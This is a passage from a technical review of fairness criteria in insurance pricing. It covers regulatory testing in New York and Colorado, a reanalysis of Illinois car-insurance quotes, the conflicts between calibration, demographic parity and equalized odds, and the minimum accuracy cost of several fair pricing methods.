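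In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, New York's regulator encourages insurers to assess whether their prices have disproportionate adverse effects on similarly situated customers or on a protected group, but lets them choose the method (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Comparing similarly situated customers allows for some differences in risk, depending on which customers count as similar, while simply comparing protected groups does not. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) notes that an earlier draft listed several statistics, such as ratios and average differences between groups, but left open whether insurers should adjust them for risk.

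### Colorado's unfinished test

The Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft test for life insurers in September 2023. Insurers would first infer each applicant's ethnicity from their name and address, using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). They would then use regression to estimate how approvals or premiums differ between ethnic groups, adjusting for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If they found a statistically significant gap above 5 percentage points in approvals, or above 5% of the average premium, they would compare each external variable's coefficient in regressions with and without ethnicity. A change in the coefficient would suggest that the variable stands in for ethnicity.

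The draft's first step is stricter than the statute because it does not adjust for expected claims, so a gap that reflects a difference in risk can still trigger the second step. In June 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers presented an alternative that would compare people with the same model output. That comparison could detect unequal treatment that an insurer adds after the model's prediction, but it would miss a proxy effect within the prediction.

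Neither version is in force. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the Division had still not adopted a testing rule when it reissued its guidance on 10 June 2026, so life, car and health insurers did not have to describe such tests in their annual reports. They must still comply with Colorado's governance regulation, which the state extended from life insurance to car and health insurance in 2025. The deadline for full compliance was 1 July 2026, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. Insurers must document that their external data are credible, relevant and suited to their purpose, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Other states are considering tests too. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports one proposal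 from 4 December 2026.

The coefficient comparison can miss a proxy effect when it is applied to prices rather than claims. In the garage case of the postcode example, the unawareness price is €128 higher in South than in North. That price depends only on the postcode, so adding ethnicity to a regression of prices leaves the postcode coefficient at €128, and the test detects no proxy. Adding ethnicity to a regression of claims reduces the coefficient from €128 to €110, a drop of 14%, which reveals the proxy effect. In a regression of prices, the coefficient can shift only if the regression omits or misdescribes something that the insurer uses.

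### The reanalysis of 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker point out that the usual formulas for the margin of error in these tests assume random noise in the outcome, whereas a pricing algorithm always gives the same customer the same quote. The regression's errors come instead from the parts of the price list that its simple formula doesn't fit, and they may be larger for some kinds of postcode than for others. Huang and Hooker therefore calculate the margin of error with a "sandwich" formula, which allows for such differences.

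They applied it to car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. The data cover 34 Illinois insurers and 923 postcodes, of which 104 are minority postcodes, meaning that at least half the population is non-white. For each insurer, they modelled the logarithm of the premium using the postcode's minority status, its average claim cost and whether it is in Chicago. The corrected standard error of the estimated gap between minority and other postcodes ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary one, so the ordinary standard error can be too large or too small.

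The larger change came in the proxy test, which compares the coefficient on average claim cost with and without the minority indicator. The usual method treats the two regressions as independent and adds their variances. But both use the same quotes, so their errors largely cancel, and the variance of the difference is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′),

where φ and φ′ are the two coefficients. Leaving out the last term makes the margin of error far too wide. With it, the standard error fell by 92% on average, and the number of insurers with a statistically significant shift went from 0 to all 34. For Farmers Automobile, the coefficient shifted by 22%. That was 1.07 standard errors under the usual method and 12.59 under the new one. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers whose coefficient shifted by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves. A threshold of 9.2% would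 have flagged 22.

Including the covariance is right in principle, but the published formula for it is flawed. It uses the logarithm of the premium, whereas the sandwich formula for the minority gap uses only the unexplained part of that logarithm. Quoting premiums in cents instead of dollars adds a constant to every logarithm, which correctly leaves the shift unchanged but wrongly changes the standard error. The 92% reduction and the count of 34 are therefore unreliable until someone recalculates them with a formula that does not depend on the currency unit.

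The 34 results are also not independent of one another. Algebraically, the shift equals the insurer's minority gap multiplied by a number that describes how minority status varies with claim costs across postcodes. That number is the same for every insurer because they all quoted for the same postcodes, and it is about 0.09 based on the published figures. The proxy test is therefore largely a rescaled version of the test for a price gap. Several of the insurers belong to the same corporate group, and some have identical results.

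The price gap did not depend on the correction. Huang and Hooker tested conditional demographic parity by placing the burden of proof on each insurer to show that its gap lay within set limits. All 34 insurers failed. Premiums in minority postcodes were $34 to $158 a year (9% to 43%) higher than in white postcodes with similar average claims. However, the result depends on the limits. Half of the insurers failed only the limit of 5% of the average premium and would have passed a looser one based on the four-fifths ratio used in US employment law.

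These data cannot show that any particular insurer discriminates. The quotes are for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and may differ from what people paid. The measure of risk is an average over all insurers for 2012–2014, which the insurance industry criticised as a poor guide to each company's own claims. The analysis makes only two adjustments, so legitimate rating factors missing from the data could explain part of the gap. The formulas treat postcodes as independent, although neighbouring ones often share a price zone. The only "proxy" tested was average claim cost, so the results do not identify a rating factor that an insurer could remove.

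Even with better data on prices and claims, regulators would often have to guess ethnicity. Suppose that, in the simple case, one in five people labelled as group B belongs to group A, and one in twenty labelled as group A belongs to group B. If these mistakes are unrelated to price, the measured gap is €45 instead of the true €60. If the method instead labels everyone in North as group A and everyone in South as group B, the measured gap is €100.

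Xin and colleagues used records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, matched to standard car premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Inferring race with BIFSG instead of using the self-reports overstated the estimated premium gap for Black voters and understated it for Asian voters. More accurate labels would not necessarily remove this bias, because it also depends on whether the remaining errors occur in postcodes with high or low premiums.

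## Why the fairness criteria conflict

In the postcode example, prices of €100 and €200 satisfy calibration within groups but fail demographic parity and equalized odds, while a flat €150 does the reverse. No price can satisfy all three, because theft is more common in one group than in the other. The best-known proofs of such conflicts concern predictions about crime, and a shorter proof covers premiums.

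### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how, using four rates for each group:

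- p, the base rate: the share of the group who turn out positive, for example by reoffending or making a claim.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people with a high-risk label who turn out positive.
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of actual positives whom the tool labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of actual negatives whom the tool labels high-risk.

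In a group of N people, pN are positive, and the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. These make up a share PPV of everyone with that label, so the number of false positives is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N actual negatives gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose an insurer labels some customers high-risk and inspects their homes before offering cover. The two groups' base rates are 20% and 10%, and the label has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both.

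| Per 1,000 customers | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will make a claim | 200 | 100 |
| High-risk label, will claim | 120 | 60 |
| High-risk label, will not claim | 80 | 40 |
| Will not make a claim | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4.4% |

The insurer could raise group 2's false positive rate to 10% by inspecting 50 more homes whose owners will not claim. But then only 60 of the 150 homes inspected in group 2 would have owners who claim, so the group's PPV would fall to 40%.

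The theorem applies when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. For yes-or-no labels, the errors must include some false positives. A tool that produces none has an FPR of zero and a PPV of 100% in both groups, so it can meet all the criteria even if it misses some positives, as long as it misses the same share in each group. Both conditions held for COMPAS. The base rates in Chouldechova's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal PPVs and equal FNRs would have made the FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also had a lower FNR for Black defendants.

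### Scores instead of labels

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for predicted probabilities, which are closer to prices than labels are. The theorem concerns calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions. Balance requires that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that the same holds for people who turn out negative. It is weaker than equalized odds because it compares average scores rather than whole distributions.

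Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 + x − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the last equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction is then perfect, with a score of 0 for every negative and 1 for every positive. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

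An insurer cannot use the first exception because it would have to know on 1 January which cars will be stolen that year. In the simple case, the base rates are 1.2% and 1.8%. Among customers whose cars were not stolen, group A paid €119.84 on average and group B paid €179.84, the same €60 gap as among all customers.

The gap is so wide because theft is hard to predict. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, measure how far each group's average score lies from the overall average among people with the same outcome. They prove that, for the most accurate score, this distance is at least the share of variance that is noise times the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. In the simple case, noise makes up 99.8% of the variance and each group's expected cost is €30 from the overall average, so the minimum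 is just under €30. The minimum is much lower where outcomes are easy to predict, so equalized odds is a worse fit for insurance than for many other uses of prediction.

When base rates differ, demographic parity and the two balance conditions can all hold only if people who go on to claim pay the same on average as people who do not. Suppose that in both groups non-claimants pay x on average and claimants pay y. A group with claim rate p then pays (1 − p)x + py on average, which can be equal for two different values of p only if x = y. An insurer can therefore combine demographic parity with equalized odds only if its prices have no correlation with whether people claim. A flat price satisfies all three conditions, which Kleinberg and colleagues overlook when they say that demographic parity is incompatible with the balance conditions if base rates differ.

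### The proof for premiums

For premiums, the conflict between calibration and demographic parity takes two lines to prove. Calibration within groups requires

E[Y | π, D = d] = π.

Averaging both sides over everyone in group d gives

E[Y | D = d] = E[π | D = d].

Each group's average premium must equal its average claims. If average claims differ between groups, average premiums differ too, so even the weak form of demographic parity is impossible. Even an insurer that predicted every claim perfectly and charged exactly that amount would have a higher average premium for the group with higher average claims.

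Allowing for a profit margin does not remove the conflict. Denuit and colleagues consider a looser version of calibration, in which people who pay the same price must cost the same on average in every group, but that cost need not equal the price. Full demographic parity is still impossible when average claims differ between groups, because groups with the same distribution of prices and the same average cost at each price must have the same average claims.

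The same arithmetic applies to a partial correction. In the simple case, group A costs €120 on average and group B €180. If the insurer charges average premiums of €140 and €160, the gap narrows from €60 to €20, but group A pays €20 more than it costs and group B €20 less. These two differences add up to the €40 reduction in the gap.

Some countries deliberately accept that cross-subsidy. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* gives the example of private health insurance in Ireland, where everyone on a plan pays the same premium whatever their health. The system relies on a risk equalisation scheme, which compensates insurers whose customers cost more. Lawmakers elsewhere may not realise they face a choice. PartnerRe (2026), which insures other insurers, finds that bills and regulations sometimes list potentially contradictory measures of fairness.

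### Where accuracy comes in

These theorems show that fairness criteria conflict with each other. None of the proofs above uses a measure of accuracy, so they don't establish that fairness makes predictions worse, although people often cite the theorems as proof of this. In the simple case, €100 and €200 are the most accurate prices possible, and the insurer could keep them if a regulator required only calibration within groups.

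The best-estimate price is always calibrated within groups. Everyone in group d whose best-estimate price is €200 has an expected cost of €200 given what the insurer knows, so their average cost is also €200. A price that is not calibrated within groups therefore differs from the best-estimate price and has some excess error.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far a price can depart from calibration without losing accuracy. For squared error, the average miscalibration in euros is at most the square root of the excess error. This holds because miscalibration is calculated by averaging the pricing errors of people who share a group and a price, and averaging can cancel errors but not increase them.

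A calibrated price can still be a poor predictor. Liu and colleagues give the example of predicting the group's average outcome for each of its members, which in the postcode case means pricing by ethnicity alone.

Denuit and colleagues prove that an insurer can correct miscalibrated prices without increasing expected error by replacing each price with the average cost of the people in the same group who pay that price. They tested a version of this method on a French car insurance dataset with 677,991 entries, using three bands of vehicle age as the groups. Calibrating prices within the bands as well as overall reduced deviance on new policies by 0.3% compared with calibrating them only overall, but it also lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.69. The insurer could legally charge the corrected prices because vehicle age is an ordinary rating factor. If the groups were defined by a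 protected attribute, the corrected prices would usually depend on that attribute, and a ban on using it would make them illegal.

An insurer that may not use the protected attribute can get close to calibration within groups only if other information makes up for the missing attribute. It largely did when Liu and colleagues predicted which of 48,842 people in a US dataset earned more than $50,000. Leaving out sex and race made the predictions only slightly less calibrated. As the researchers added training data, accuracy and calibration improved, but the violation of equalized odds did not shrink.

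Other information can make up for a missing attribute by revealing it, which is how proxy discrimination works. In the garage case, the unawareness prices of €104 and €232 are wrong by €9.60 on average for people in the same group and postcode. The discrimination-free prices, raised to €112 and €224 to cover total claims, are wrong by €14.40 on average. Removing the proxy effect therefore moves prices further from calibration within groups.

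A few theorems derive a loss of accuracy directly. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) distinguishes them from proofs that criteria are incompatible, and shows that requiring equal average errors in every group can raise the overall error, because the overall error can then be no smaller than the lowest error possible for the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict. The result is correct, but the rule makes little sense for premiums. In the simple case, group B's claims are noisier because thefts are more common. To equalise squared errors, the insurer would have to misprice group A's policies by about €763 each, when they cost €120 on average.

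### When the criteria nearly agree

Regulators rarely insist on exact equality, and approximate versions of the criteria might be compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that their three conditions can be approximately met only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but they do not say how near in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR that satisfy Chouldechova's equation for two groups at once. Allowing each rate to differ by up to 10 percentage points between the groups raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. These counts are rough because they include only whole-percentage rates, and some base rates have more whole-number solutions than others.

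Bell and colleagues also searched real data for lists of high-risk people that would meet all three criteria. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men had the outcome, they found such lists at every length they tried. In Ukrainian language exam data, where the base rates were 4% for female students and 11% for male students, they found none. The search used people's actual outcomes to choose who went on a list, so a model that has to predict those outcomes might not find a suitable list even where one exists.

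A tolerance for differences between groups helps an insurer only if the groups' average costs are close in relative terms. A tolerance in percentage points is misleading when claims are rare. Theft rates of 1.2% and 1.8% differ by only 0.6 points, well within a 5-point tolerance, yet the higher-risk group pays 50% more. If average claims differed by 3%, calibrated premiums would also differ by 3%, which is within a limit of 5% of the average premium, like the one in Colorado's draft test. But in Antonio's car portfolio, the expected cost is about €149 a year for women and €205 for men, a difference too large for such a small tolerance to cover.

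Having several protected attributes can make the conflict between the criteria worse. Bell and colleagues show that the largest difference in base rates between groups defined by both sex and ethnicity is at least as large as the difference by sex or ethnicity alone. They also find that the criteria are easier to reconcile when a model selects only a few people. That could help when an insurer chooses which claims to investigate for fraud, but in pricing the insurer has to set a price for every customer.

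### Whether fairness requires all of them

Some philosophers respond that the conflict matters less if most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that people receive coins at random, each labeled with its true probability of landing heads, and then go at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

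Suppose room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. An algorithm scores each person by their coin's probability of landing heads and predicts heads when the score is above 50%. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads. Room A has a false positive rate of 30%, a false negative rate of 10% and a PPV of 75%, while room B has rates of 40% and 40% and a PPV of 60%. Because the algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, Hedden concludes that a criterion it violates cannot be necessary for fairness. Of the eleven criteria he considers, this argument rules out all but calibration within groups. The average score is 50% in both rooms, so these numbers do not violate the weak form of demographic parity, but a random draw that put more of the high-probability coins in one room would.

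*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also rejects demographic parity and equalized odds as standards for insurance premiums. One reason to prefer calibration, given by Denuit and colleagues, is that people who pay the same premium then get the same expected payout, whichever group they belong to.

Critics have raised two objections to the argument. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply, written with three co-authors, which argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that even calibration is unnecessary for fairness, because we do not usually think a lack of calibration makes a hiring process unfairly biased.

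Hedden's example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it is less helpful to an insurer accused of unfairness in a particular market. Hedden accepts that race and gender, unlike the rooms in his example, have historically been grounds for oppression and influence the features that algorithms use. If group B lives in South because landlords in North turned its members away, a regulator can object to the resulting premiums without claiming that every price gap is unfair. Hedden would prefer to address such injustice separately, just as a government could keep a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers and cut those drivers' taxes. He grants that changing the algorithm may be the second-best option if other remedies are politically impossible.

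Calibration within groups survives Hedden's argument, but insurers often cannot legally meet this criterion. Hedden considers a version of his example in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. Only an algorithm that uses the room can then be calibrated within groups. If he had to give up one requirement, Hedden would give up blindness to group membership, whereas a ban on using a protected attribute requires blindness even when that prevents calibration.

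More information can sometimes remove this conflict. In the garage case, ethnicity predicts theft only because the insurer does not know who has a garage. If it asked, it could ignore ethnicity when setting prices and keep them calibrated within groups, although group B would still pay more on average.

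## The least that each fairness rule can cost

The impossibility proofs show which fairness criteria conflict, but not how much accuracy an insurer loses by obeying one of them. A fairness rule permits only some prices, and the most accurate of these is the one closest to the best estimate. The average squared gap between that price and the best estimate is the smallest excess error possible under the rule. For several rules, this minimum has an exact formula.

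### An example with one rating factor

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, use an example simple enough to solve by hand. The only rating factor, X, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. It could be annual mileage, from the lowest to the highest. The protected attribute D is either 0 or 1, and the probability that D = 1 equals X, so drivers with high mileage more often belong to group 1. The two groups are equally large. Expected claims are

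μ(X, D) = 1/2 + X + D.

If one unit is €100, expected claims are €100 higher at the highest mileage than at the lowest, and €100 higher for group 1 than for the other group. Expected claims average €150. The paper uses the example to measure unfairness rather than lost accuracy, so the excess errors below are new calculations from its assumptions.

The best-estimate price is μ(X, D), so it has no excess error. Average mileage is 1/3 in group 0 and 2/3 in group 1, so the groups pay €83 and €217 on average, a gap of 4/3 in the example's units.

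### Leaving out the protected attribute

Among drivers with mileage X, the average of D is X, so the unawareness price is 1/2 + X + X = 1/2 + 2X. Its error for an individual driver is D − X. At a given mileage, the average of (D − X)² is X(1 − X), the variance of a yes-or-no variable with probability X. Averaging over all mileages gives a mean squared error of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

No other price based on mileage alone has a smaller excess error. For any such price π(X),

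E[(μ(X, D) − π(X))²] = E[(μ(X, D) − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − π(X))²].

The first term on the right is the loss of accuracy from not using D, which is 1/6 whatever the insurer charges. The second term is zero only for the unawareness price. A ban on using the protected attribute therefore causes a loss of at least 1/6 here. The minimum loss is the same under conditional demographic parity if mileage is an accepted factor, because drivers with equal mileage must then pay equal prices.

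### Removing the proxy effect

The unawareness price rises by €200 from the lowest mileage to the highest, twice the true effect of driving more. The discrimination-free price removes the excess by averaging expected costs over the protected groups with fixed weights. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues gave this method a general mathematical basis in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022), and they credit economists with using essentially the same procedure in 2011.

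With weights of one half, the price in the example is ½(1/2 + X) + ½(3/2 + X) = 1 + X. It is €50 too high for everyone in group 0 and €50 too low for everyone in group 1, so the excess error is (1/2)² = 1/4.

An insurer might avoid proxy discrimination more cheaply with some other price. The 2026 paper defines a wider set of prices without proxy discrimination:

π(X) = c + Σ μ(X, d) × v_d,

where c is any constant and the weights v_d are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The set includes flat prices and every mixture of a flat price with a discrimination-free one. In the example, these are the prices whose slope b in mileage lies between 0 and 1. With the right average level, their excess error is 1/6 + (2 − b)²/12, which is smallest at b = 1. The price 1 + X is therefore the cheapest way to meet the rule.

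However, the price 1 + X is not calibrated. Drivers who pay 1 + X cost 1/2 + 2X on average, so those with the highest mileage pay €200 and cost €250. If the insurer corrected this by charging each price group its average cost, it would return to the unawareness price and its proxy effect.

In the 2022 paper's fictional health insurance portfolio, the proxy effect of smoking is larger than its true effect. Smokers make 0.229 claims a year and non-smokers 0.176, so an insurer that ignores sex charges smokers 30% more. But smokers make only 13% more claims than non-smokers among women, and 5% more among men. The rest of the difference arises because women claim more often and account for 85% of smokers' cover but 30% of non-smokers'. If the insurer instead weights the sexes by their shares of the whole portfolio, smokers pay 9% more. These prices fall 1.1% short of total claims, so the insurer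 has to raise them all slightly. After that, the square root of the excess error is about 16% of the average cost, compared with 13% for the unawareness price.

### Equal price distributions when the insurer may use D

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently found the most accurate way to achieve demographic parity when the insurer may use D in its quotes:

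1. Calculate the customer's best-estimate price.
2. Find the customer's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group with a lower price.
3. Look up the best-estimate price at that rank in every group.
4. Charge the average of those prices, weighted by the size of each group.

As a formula,

π*(x, d) = Σ p_d′ × Q_d′(F_d(μ(x, d))),

where the sum runs over all groups d′, F_d turns a price into a rank in group d, Q_d′ turns a rank into a price in group d′, and p_d′ is the share of customers in group d′. The common distribution that results is a *Wasserstein barycentre*, an average of the groups' price distributions. Its name comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far prices must move to turn one distribution into another.

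The method keeps the ranking within each group because swapping people is expensive. Suppose two customers cost €100 and €200 and must take the prices €130 and €170 between them. In the original order, each price is €30 from the customer's cost, but in the reverse order each is €70 away. Once ranks match, everyone at the same rank pays the same amount, and the amount with the smallest squared error is their average cost. For two groups, the minimum excess error is therefore

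p₀p₁ × the average of [Q₁(u) − Q₀(u)]² over all ranks u from 0 to 1.

In the example, the share of group 0 with mileage below x is 1 − (1 − x)², and the share of group 1 is x². The prices at rank u are therefore

Q₀(u) = 3/2 − √(1 − u) and Q₁(u) = 3/2 + √u.

The squared difference is 1 + 2√(u(1 − u)). The average of √(u(1 − u)) is about 0.393, so the average squared difference is about 1.785. Multiplying by p₀p₁ = 1/4 gives an excess error of about 0.446.

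The insurer still covers its claims, and the prices are calibrated overall because people at each rank pay their average cost. But when two drivers have identical rating factors, the one who costs more can pay less. For example, a driver from group 0 with a mileage of 1/2 costs €100 but ranks above 75% of that group, and so pays €168. A driver from group 1 with the same mileage costs €200 but ranks above only 25% of that group, and so pays €132. If D were sex, the European Union's ban on sex-based premiums would rule out such prices.

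The theorem also assumes that no block of customers shares the same best-estimate price, which is rarely true of a rating table with a few classes. In the simple postcode example, expected costs are €100 in North and €200 in South. Matching ranks gives prices of €100, €150 and €200, but the insurer would have to decide by lottery which members of group A in North pay €100 and which pay €150. The square root of the excess error is then €39. Without the lottery, the best price that satisfies parity is a flat €150, which raises that figure to €50. Chzhen and colleagues' algorithm also breaks ties at random, by adding a tiny random amount to each prediction.

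Most of the excess error in the mileage example comes from equalising the groups' average prices. If two groups' average claims differ by g, any price with equal group averages has an excess error of at least p₀p₁g². In this example, the minimum is ¼ × (4/3)² = 0.444, compared with 0.446 for full parity. An insurer can reach this minimum by adding a fixed amount to every price in one group and subtracting a fixed amount from every price in the other.

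The bound is easy to apply elsewhere because it requires only group sizes and average claims. In Antonio's car portfolio, women cost about €149 a year in claims and men €205, and women account for 56% of the cover. Charging both groups the same average premium would mean a root excess error of at least €28, on an average premium of €174. The unawareness price has a root excess error of just under €20. Allowing the group averages to differ by 5% of the average premium would lower the minimum error from €28 to about €24. Le Gouic and colleagues prove a general version of this bound for rules that depend only on how prices are distributed in each group.

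### Demographic parity without D in the quote

An insurer may have to satisfy parity without using D in its quotes. Parity requires price to be independent of group, so half the drivers at every price must belong to group 1. In this example, the share of drivers at a given price who belong to group 1 equals the average mileage of drivers at that price. Average mileage is therefore 1/2 and expected claims are €150 at every price. Since price differences cannot follow differences in expected claims, the best price is a flat €150. Its excess error is 1/2, the sum of 1/6 for not using D and 1/3 for the variance of the unawareness price.

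Other prices would also satisfy the rule. For instance, the insurer could charge drivers with very low or very high mileage more than those in the middle, but this would only add error.

With more rating factors, the best price need not be flat. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) shows that for two groups, the best price generally depends on both the customer's expected cost given the rating factors and how strongly those factors suggest membership of one group. An insurer that is not allowed to use D would in effect have to estimate it. The price proportional to X₁ − X₂/9 in the earlier discussion of Company 1 worked this way.

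Divol and Gaucher also prove that such a correction changes how risks are ranked within a group. If the unawareness price violates parity and no one's group can be determined with certainty from the rating factors, then any price that satisfies parity without using D must reverse the order of some people in the same group who have different unawareness prices, or charge them the same. The barycentre avoids this, but only by using D. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) reports that methods for the case without D had only partial theoretical support.

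### The prices compared

| Price | Excess error | Root of excess error | Variance of prices | Gap in group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, 1/2 + X + D | 0 | €0 | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| Unawareness, 1/2 + 2X | 1/6 | €41 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Discrimination-free, 1 + X | 1/4 | €50 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Barycentre, needs D when quoting | 0.446 | €67 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Flat, parity without D when quoting | 1/2 | €71 | 0 | 0 |

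The unawareness price and the discrimination-free price both rise with mileage, so they rank all drivers identically and have the same normalized Gini index. Removing the proxy effect, by moving from the unawareness price to the discrimination-free price, raises the excess error by half and cuts the variance of prices by three-quarters. The ratio of the highest price to the lowest falls from five to two. A reader who saw only the Gini index would wrongly conclude that removing the proxy effect changed neither accuracy nor risk differentiation.

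No price that leaves the same gap between the groups' average prices is more accurate than the discrimination-free price, even if it uses D. With two equal groups, narrowing the gap by r means an accuracy loss of at least r²/4, and the discrimination-free price narrows it by 1 with a loss of exactly 1/4. The unawareness price narrows the gap by 2/3 with a loss of 1/6, whereas an insurer using D could do the same with a loss of 1/9. The discrimination-free price achieves the minimum loss here because D adds the same €100 to everyone's expected claims. Where the effect of D varies with mileage, its loss can exceed the minimum.

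The table omits calibration within groups because the best-estimate price already satisfies it, so its cost is zero. The cost of equalized odds depends on the full distribution of claims, which the example doesn't specify, but it is at most 1/2 because a flat price satisfies equalized odds.

The minimum loss of accuracy under counterfactual fairness depends on why mileage and D are related. If belonging to group 1 does not influence mileage, a driver's price must stay the same when only D changes. The most accurate such price is the unawareness price, with a loss of 1/6. If group membership does influence mileage, and a driver would have kept the same rank in the other group, the price may depend only on that rank. The most accurate price is then the barycentre, with a loss of 0.446. As in the postcode example, customer records alone are not enough to determine which loss applies.

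Squared error is only one way to define the closest fair price. In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) adjust the probabilities in the claims model so that small changes in a protected attribute no longer affect the price. They choose the smallest adjustment that achieves this, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. The result may not be the fair price with the lowest squared error.

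### Partial correction

A regulator may settle for a smaller gap instead of none. An insurer can then move each price a fraction t of the way from the best estimate μ to the barycentre price π*:

π_t = (1 − t)μ + tπ*

The gap in group averages shrinks by the fraction t. Each customer's error is μ − π_t = t(μ − π*), so the excess error is t² times its value under full parity. Removing a tenth of the gap produces 1% of the excess error under full parity, and removing half produces 25%. Removing the last tenth adds 19%.

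In *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) prove that no other price does better by their measure of unfairness, the average squared Wasserstein distance between each group's price distribution and the barycentre. For the best-estimate price, this unfairness equals the excess error of full parity. Choosing t = 1 − √α leaves a share α of this unfairness. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the same rule to counterfactual fairness.

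Chzhen and Schreuder point out that halving unfairness reduces accuracy by only about 8.5% as much as full parity does. The figure is correct, but it makes partial fairness look better than it is. Their measure of unfairness is squared, so halving it narrows the gap in group averages by just 29%.

Squared error is also why the first steps toward parity lose little accuracy. In euros, the square root of the excess error grows in proportion to t, so closing half the gap in the example produces a typical mispricing of €33, half of the €67 for full parity. Small corrections do little harm to an insurer if harm grows with the square of its pricing errors, but if customers leave in proportion to how much they overpay, the first step does as much harm as a later step of the same size.

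Zhang and colleagues' α-fair premium is also a partial correction, but it limits price differences only among people with the same rating factors. At a mileage of 1/2, the expected costs are €100 and €200. If the lower premium must be at least 75% of the higher one, the premiums with the smallest squared error are €132 and €176. Their average is €154, slightly above the average cost of €150, which the solvency condition permits because it only rules out a shortfall. At α = 1, where everyone pays the unawareness price, the gap in group averages is still 2/3, so this method cannot reach demographic parity in the example.

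### When the cost is zero

Leaving out D loses no accuracy if D adds no predictive information to the rating factors, or if the rating factors reveal D completely. In the first case, the discrimination-free price loses no accuracy either. The discrimination-free price is also no less accurate than the unawareness price if the rating factors are independent of D, because there is no proxy effect to remove.

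Suppose that high-mileage drivers more often belong to the cheaper group. Leaving out D then makes the price rise too slowly with mileage instead of too fast. In a variant of the example, Lindholm and colleagues find that the unawareness price is a mixture of a flat price and the discrimination-free price, so under the 2026 definition it counts as free of proxy discrimination and needs no correction. This is debatable, because mileage still affects the price partly through what it reveals about D.

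Demographic parity loses no accuracy only if best-estimate prices already have the same distribution in every group. Equal average claims are not enough, because the averages could match even if one group had only medium risks and the other an equal mix of low and high risks. Full parity would still require the insurer to change prices in that case. All these losses are measured against recorded claims, so they can be misleading if the records are biased.

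Parity is more often possible without losing accuracy in classification, where the output is a yes or a no. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, plot the smallest possible increase in error against the amount of fairness required. The curve stays at zero up to the level of fairness that the most accurate classifier already has. Suppose an insurer accepts everyone with less than a 10% chance of a claim. If everyone in one group has a 2% risk and everyone in the other has a 4% risk, it accepts them all, and parity in acceptance doesn't reduce accuracy. Parity in prices would reduce it, because premiums based on risk would be twice as high for the second group.

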